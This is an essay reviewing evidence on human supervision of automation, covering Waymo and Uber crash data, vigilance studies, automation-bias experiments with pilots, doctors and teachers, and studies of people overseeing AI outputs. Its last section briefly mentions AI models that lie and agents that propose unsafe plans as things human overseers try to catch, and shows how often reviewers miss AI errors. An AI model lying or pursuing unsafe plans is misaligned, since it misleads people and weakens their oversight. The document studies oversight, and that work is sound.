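Automated cars can also have crashes that a person would have avoided. If automation prevents 90 of every 100 crashes and causes 5 new ones, crashes fall by 85%. If it prevents 40 and causes 50, they rise by 10%. Both outcomes are compatible with the 94% figure, because it covers only the crashes people had and omits their crash-free driving.

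### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The researchers, who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. They calculated the human crash rate from police records and state estimates of miles driven. This benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo used, which did not include freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most.

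Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the benchmark. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The allowance raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

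An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The difference was only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few Waymo crashes (two) for a useful comparison.

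Companies have to report far more minor incidents than drivers do. To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues read a description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes and excluded 308. Without these exclusions, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308. Across all companies, only 16% of the excluded crashes had any recorded police involvement, so errors on that scale seem unlikely.

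The study provides weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers had only about one per 45 million miles. Cars no safer than human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of going 50 million miles without one. Waymo's own later figures are more informative. Its cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with a benchmark of about 58.

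Injuries are harder to compare than crashes because a driverless taxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty when they crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that crashes of driverless cars were less likely to cause an injury than crashes of human-driven cars, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. Empty cars affect injury comparisons more than they affect the 68% difference in crashes.

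The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. A careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Di Lillo and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of people driving recent-model cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries in that comparison. None of these comparisons of crash rates and insurance claims isolates sober, attentive drivers. In 2022, Waymo's researchers compared its software with a model of such a driver in simulations of real fatal crashes, and the software avoided more of them.

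Unlike the 94% figure, this evidence can support removing drivers, because it compares the machine with people on similar roads, accounts for how far each drove, and includes crashes the machine caused. The conclusion applies to Waymo's cars on the kinds of street they used. It may not hold for other companies, which publish too little mileage for anyone to calculate a crash rate. Waymo has not removed people entirely, since its staff assist the cars remotely. None of these studies tested whether a supervisor in the driver's seat would make Waymo's cars even safer.

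### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals the longer they kept watch. In a study published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial, one step per second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to respond to each double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

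This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Researchers have reproduced it many times with different sights and sounds, and the evidence for it is far stronger than for ego depletion. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that people's ability to tell signals from non-signals often fell during a session, but that the size of the drop depended on the task. The drop tends to be bigger when the task moves fast or when people have to compare what they see with something they remember. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decrement is a real loss of ability and how much is a growing reluctance to respond.

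Working conditions also affect how well people keep watch. In Mackworth's experiments, the decline largely disappeared when volunteers rested for half an hour between half-hour sessions, or when they learned after each signal whether they had caught it. The English mammogram readers, who set their own pace and chose their own breaks, were as good at detecting cancer after many images as at the start. Someone supervising a car can't control the pace of traffic, and may go months without a failure that shows whether they were paying attention.

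Even after two hours, Mackworth's volunteers were still watching the test clock and caught more than 70% of the signals. Complacency is a more serious problem in automated cars, because a complacent supervisor may not be watching the road at all.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself on mapped routes. Its operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

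| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
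| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was walking across the road. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about violent braking after false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began.

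Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on and the sensors working perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It ruled out fatigue and concluded that her long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency".

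Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads. That fits complacency better than a gradual loss of vigilance. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which may have taught her that little would happen. One crash can't prove that the automation caused her to use her phone, but in less than a year Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it checked its in-car videos infrequently.

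Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. This allowed Uber to run more cars, but the NTSB concluded that it also gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or told the operator to put her phone away.

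The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's lax oversight as contributing factors. A survey that allowed one critical reason per crash might have recorded only an inattentive driver, leaving out the software's mistakes and a brick pattern on the median beside the crash site that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the brick pattern with rocks.

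### Drivers who use partial automation

Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, but anyone can buy a car with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In 2024, two Ford cars using one such system, BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

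Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Homendy said at the hearing that drivers using such systems are much more likely than other drivers to look at phones or dashboard screens. She called the systems convenience features rather than safety features. The safety campaigner Cathy Chase told Fortune (2026) that people get bored when they trust a system to drive and "look for something else to do".

Part of this difference may arise because drivers tend to switch the systems on for long, easy stretches of road, where they might look at their phones anyway. Crash investigations leave out the occasions when a driver notices a mistake and takes over, so they can't measure how often drivers catch mistakes. They do show that the driver is an unreliable last defence when the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle.

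Drivers may learn to satisfy an attention monitor without paying attention. In a 2024 IIHS study led by Alexandra Mueller, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and triggered more than 3,800 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. With practice they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also spent more time on other activities. Cameras that track a driver's eyes are harder to fool, but the one in BlueCruise did not prevent the two fatal crashes.

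After the Tempe crash, Uber brought back the second person in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB approved of these changes, but Uber also made its software safer and lowered the cars' top speed, so its later record can't show how much the monitoring helped. To measure that, a company would need to randomly assign operators to different kinds of monitoring and compare how many simulated failures they catch.

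A person supervising a car as good as Waymo's would have very few crashes to prevent. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes, about one every 5 million miles. Someone who supervised 30,000 miles a year would face such a crash about once every 170 years. Near misses would be more common than these crashes, but so would chances to grab the wheel when the car was doing nothing wrong.

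## Experiments on following wrong advice, from flight simulators to classrooms

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because the experimenters decide when the machine will be wrong. Crash investigators, by contrast, hear about drivers who missed a mistake but rarely about those who noticed one and took over. Researchers have run these experiments since the early 1990s, at first with simulated cockpits and more recently with doctors and teachers. In most of them, people followed some of the machine's wrong advice and overlooked some of what it failed to flag. Researchers agree much less on whether people trust a machine more than an equally accurate person or medical test.

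### A cockpit aid that was right 88% of the time

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one of the early experiments on automation bias. Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, *Automation*, gives the results in more detail.

Eighty students flew a simulated plane. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight short flights. Half the students had a computer that announced these events and told them what to press. It stayed silent for six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the computer could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

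On average, students with the computer missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). These misses were errors of omission. The students with the computer also made errors of commission by following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), which a glance at the gauges or map would have prevented. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

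In the experiment Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. The paper's abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The experiment is good evidence of automation bias, but it also shows that people can do better with an aid that sometimes misleads them than with no aid.

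The students believed the computer made mistakes. They estimated that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, but they answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done.

### Steady and varying reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested complacency with a similar simulation. Twenty-four adults tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four meters for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. If the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

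For half the participants, the computer detected a steady share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In the first ten minutes, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. From the second ten minutes on, the steady group caught significantly fewer. After 40 minutes, the varying group was catching more than 80% of the misses. The steady group didn't fully catch up even when the computer stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes.

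*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which covered two experiments and 40 people, reported the same pattern. The difference disappeared when watching the meters was the only task, because people then detected failures very efficiently. This suggests that complacency depends partly on where people direct their attention when they have several things to do.

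The instructions may have contributed. In the 1992 version, the researchers told participants to focus on the other two tasks because the computer would do the monitoring, but also to supervise the computer. The experiment measured only how many failures people caught, not how often they checked. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that someone who checks exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures.

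However, people whose computer missed 44% of faults were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed 12.5%, which is hard to reconcile with sensible checking. Each group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly by recording which information people looked up before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault. People looked up too little to verify the diagnosis, but this experiment was also small, with 24 participants.

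### What the reviews concluded

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. They attributed both largely to attention, and concluded that practice doesn't eliminate complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias.

Two years later, Kate Goddard and colleagues published a review of 74 studies. They proposed measuring automation bias by "negative consultations", in which someone has the right answer, consults the machine and changes to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the medical studies that measured it. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong computer advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors working alone would get 20% of those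 cases wrong, they would get about 25% wrong with the bad advice.

That is much smaller than the 65% of wrong instructions the students followed. The two figures measure different things, since some doctors would have made the same mistake without any advice. Consulting a machine can also help on balance. In a 1999 study by Charles Friedman and colleagues, included in the review, doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using a diagnostic program and in 45.4% afterwards.

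### Greek teachers and wrong marks

Someone who accepts a wrong mark from a computer might have accepted it from a colleague too, so none of these figures shows whether people defer to machines in particular. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the student's five answers were right. The mark was either too harsh (four answers were right, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (one was right, so it deserved 2). The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked what mark the teacher would give.

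| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.20 points, or 14%. After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the increase was 0.30 points, the 22% they report. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the 95% interval runs from 0.63 points better to 0.41 worse, which does not rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh marks.

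The wrong mark itself seems to have mattered more than its label. Even when the mark supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points, out of an original error of 3, although they had the answers in front of them. Anchoring on the 5 could explain much of this, but the experiment can't show how much because no group graded the work without seeing a mark.

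Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because harshness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is doubtful because teachers in both versions rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark. The effect of the label was clearest among younger and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

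### Heart sounds from a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

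Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last set, so participants caught 58% of its errors. They did much better than if they had always followed its advice, but worse than participants did unaided. When questioned afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

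In the first set, participants would have scored 90% if they had accepted every answer from the AI. They scored about 81%, so they must have overturned at least 9.5% of its correct answers. When the AI was bad, its answers made participants less accurate.

### Pathologists and the 7% figure

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. The researchers used a real AI and left its mistakes in place. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of genetic test.

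The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. That 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, that rate was 28%.

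Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week may well say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens. There is stronger evidence that the AI pulled estimates towards its own. The AI's estimates had almost as much influence on the final estimates as the experts' own earlier ones, and their influence grew under time pressure. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

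### Doctors who learned too little from their patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors evidence about an AI's accuracy through the outcomes of their own decisions. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. After each decision, they saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

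The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones, when the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "high" patients and 47 for "low" ones, when the right answer was zero.

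Someone keeping count could have found the mistake. In the first experiment, a typical doctor gave the drug to about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" patients. About 19 of the "high" patients and 12 of the "low" patients recovered, or roughly 70% of each group. But the doctors made it harder to learn from their results by leaving only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug.

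This is good evidence that labels can outweigh experience, but weak evidence about AI, because Vinas and colleagues had no group that saw the same labels from a human. They found the same pattern in their 2025 experiments with members of the public, where they didn't present the classification as the work of an AI.

### People who give machines too little weight

Other experiments have found that people sometimes reject good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to bet on it than on a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. They called this algorithm aversion. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, though experienced forecasters gave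 such advice less weight than lay people did.

Public officials have also taken part in such tests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They asked participants to make a hypothetical personnel decision and showed them a prediction, supposedly from an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

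The third experiment tested civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. All three experiments are evidence against special deference to machines, but they can't rule out that people gave too much weight to both sources.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found that doctors gave an AI less weight than a familiar test. The researchers asked 372 Danish primary care doctors about hypothetical patients with a possible urinary tract infection, then showed them a result from either an AI or a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. The two were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

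Some of this caution is reasonable, because doctors have years of experience with dipsticks but only the researchers' word for how good the AI is. Despite their caution, doctors prescribed more antibiotics when they had the AI's result. Huang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in how doctors used the information. For example, when doctors saw both the AI's result and another that added nothing new, they treated the two as separate evidence. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake and also gave the AI too little weight.

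Doctors can hold on to a wrong answer even when an AI is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed severe cases 20.6% of the time. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they could see its results. The AI also flagged some moderate cases, so a flag didn't prove that a case was severe. Five readers are also too few to say much about cardiologists in general.

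### When deferring to the machine is reasonable

The same habit can produce too much trust in one experiment and too little in another. Suppose a pathologist always averages her estimate with an AI's. If she estimates 20% tumour cells and the AI estimates 40%, she answers 30%. She has given the AI too little weight if the right answer is 40%, and too much if it is 20%. Experimenters will therefore tend to find overreliance when they make the AI wrong and underreliance when they make it accurate.

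Following wrong advice is therefore not enough to show bias. Take a doctor in the heart-sound trial who is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. Assume that their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases:

- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 24 (96% of 25).
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 3 (4% of 75).
- They agree in the other 73.

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 24 of 27 cases, or 89%. If the doctor has no other information about the case, she should defer to the AI, even though she will sometimes give up a correct answer.

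But she should also notice how often they disagree. If the AI were 96% accurate, she would expect about three disagreements in ten cases. In the last set, where the AI was always wrong, she would disagree with it whenever she was right, or seven or eight times in ten. A 96% accurate AI would produce seven or more disagreements in only about one in 180 sets of ten cases, so continuing to trust it after that set is much harder to defend.

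Even so, people can't tell from a string of disagreements alone which side is failing. Participants got no feedback on the right answers, and some had never practised as doctors. Among those who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy hadn't dropped. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI made them doubt themselves.

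This defence works less well for the students in the flight simulator, because they knew that the gauges were always right. They also didn't steer measurably better than students without the aid, which weakens the argument that they skipped the gauges to concentrate on steering. The defence fails for the Greek teachers too, because they had a list of the right answers. These are the clearest cases of automation bias because the contrary evidence was reliable and in plain view.

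### Machines that fail more often than real ones

Experimenters need errors to study, so they often make the machine far worse than one that a hospital or airline would keep using.

| Experiment | How often the machine was wrong | What people could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12 of 100 events | Gauges and a map that were always right |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Missed 12.5% or 44% of faults | Meters on the screen |
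| Schlicker and colleagues | 10%, then 40%, 50% and 100% of heart sounds | Their own hearing |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors on about half the images | Their own estimates |
| Goulas and colleagues | The only mark shown | A list of right and wrong answers |
| Vinas and colleagues | Labels meaningless for all 60 patients | Patients' recoveries |

The mammography experiment with simulated AI advice has the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment also began with ten mammograms for which the suggestions were always right, to build trust.

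Experiments in which the machine is often wrong exaggerate how much harm automation bias does per case. If reviewers accept 40% of a machine's errors, they let through 200 wrong answers in 1,000 when it is wrong half the time, but 4 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The same experiments may underestimate the share of errors that people miss in practice, because someone who sees a machine fail every few minutes has more reason to check it than someone who hasn't seen it fail for a month. So neither the 58% catch rate for heart sounds nor the 35% of wrong instructions that students resisted is a safe estimate for a system that rarely fails.

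### Warnings, accountability and explanations

Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students in the same flight simulator. Telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching them about automation bias worked better. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But this training didn't help them notice events the computer had missed.

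A second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error, which is a reason for caution about Uber's decision to put a second person back in its test cars. But the student co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through. Someone whose only job is to watch might do better, since people in the 1993 experiment detected failures well when they had nothing else to do.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But in a 1998 study led by Mosier, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may reflect the kind of pilots they were more than the effect of accountability.

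Explanations of the AI's reasoning have also been disappointing. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of respiratory failure. The clinicians were 73% accurate alone, and a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement from highlighting could easily be chance. Explanations may help more when they make an answer quicker to check, as a list of sources can.

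In theory, asking people to judge before they see the advice should stop it from anchoring them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar techniques reduced overreliance in a task about the nutritional content of meals, though participants liked the more effective designs less. In the heart-sound trial, half the participants had to judge each sound first, and it didn't help. When the AI was always wrong, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer from the start. With 24 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from 2 points better to 27 points worse. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the result isn't good evidence that judging first does harm.

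Practice with failures has more support. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced some of the machine's failures during training checked it more afterwards, though still not always enough. The results on varying reliability also support it. To keep reviewers alert without making a real system less reliable, an organisation could mix in test cases with known errors and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed.

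Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers monitor the system, since they can see patterns across many patients. Having doctors judge first could help with this even if it doesn't help the individual doctor, because it records what doctors thought before the AI influenced them. A hospital that compared those first answers with the AI's could notice a sudden rise in disagreements that each doctor had blamed on their own bad ear.

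## People checking the work of AI systems and agents

In experiments, people working with an AI do worse on average than the better of the two would alone. But people and AI systems often make different mistakes, so each could in principle correct many of the other's. Researchers have so far had little success using this to improve decisions. Checking the AI's work is harder still when the AI is an agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, because the person may have to check an hour of work instead of one answer.

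### Pairs against the better partner

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 74 studies of people working with an AI on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone. They tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Telling people how confident the AI was, or how it had reached its answer, didn't make the pairs outperform the stronger partner.

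The argument for removing reviewers should be tested by comparing doctors who use the AI with the AI alone, since the AI alone is the alternative. A hospital that would never let an AI decide alone might prefer to compare doctors with and without the AI, which is an easier test for reviewers to pass. The pattern is also discouraging for reviewers because AI is outperforming its human partners in more and more tasks.

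Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies had conditions that told participants which answers were right. The table uses Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d*. A negative number means the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

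| Conditions | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations from the AI, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations from the AI and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. The last row is also based on only 24 results.

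Many real reviewers also work without feedback. An editor who rejects a paper on an AI's advice rarely learns whether the advice was good. The negative rows may be more realistic for these reviewers.

### Different mistakes on the same questions

Shi and colleagues measured how much people's mistakes differ from an AI's on tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as spotting a model's lies, recognising an agent's unsafe plans and checking facts. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 online workers. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers treated the most common answer as the group's answer.

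Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect choice between the two would therefore score 78.0%, failing only where both were wrong.

Nobody could reach that score in practice, because part of the gap is luck. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip is right on half of the AI's errors, so someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or the coin could raise an AI's score from 65.3% to 82.7%. Shi and colleagues also picked tasks on which the models they screened scored below 70%. The possible gain would be smaller on tasks that AI does well.

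People's errors overlapped less with the AI's than a second AI's errors did, which is a better sign that people contribute something. On the items reserved for testing, choosing perfectly between the committee's answer and one of the models' would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's. An organisation that can get only one second opinion therefore has a reason to get it from people, provided it has some way of telling when they are right.

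### Deciding whom to believe

Routing means sending each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 cases. It gets 665 right of the 700 it is confident about and 150 right of the 300 it is unsure about, for a total of 815. If people would get 210 of the unsure cases right, sending those cases to them raises the total to 875. If people find the same cases hard and also get 150 right, the total stays at 815 and routing only takes up their time.

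Dividing cases between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence has helped in fact-checking. In an online study, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. Showing them its predictions on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Rishub Jain and colleagues likewise found that combining people's and an AI's fact-checks according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

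Jain also led the project by Shi and colleagues, where the same idea failed on a wider range of tasks. Only one side, human or AI, was right on 28.2% of the items, and on 55% of those it was Sonnet. Always choosing Sonnet's answer would therefore be right on more than half of these items, and a router has to do better than that. The team tried choosing the more confident side, deferring to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and using both confidence scores to predict who would be right.

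Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, routing did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than always using the better source, even though the researchers picked the rule with the best test score for each combination. That choice should have biased the comparison in routing's favor.

Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and Gemini's had an AUC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. Agreement within the human committee scored 0.64. A router that relies on the AI's confidence will also tend not to send the AI's confident mistakes to people, and those may be the mistakes that most need review.

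### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also gave people AI help before they answered. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each.

| Committee accuracy | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got right alone | about 76% | about 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |

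Overall accuracy hardly changed because two large changes cancelled out. If the committee's answer had always replaced Sonnet's, the false-override rate would have fallen from about 24% to 16%, but the catch rate would also have fallen, from 37% to 21%. Neither committee would have met the break-even condition.

In another version, Gemini split each question into parts, answered the parts it was sure of and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so the overall score alone would misleadingly suggest that this help made people better overseers. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided committees gave the right answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

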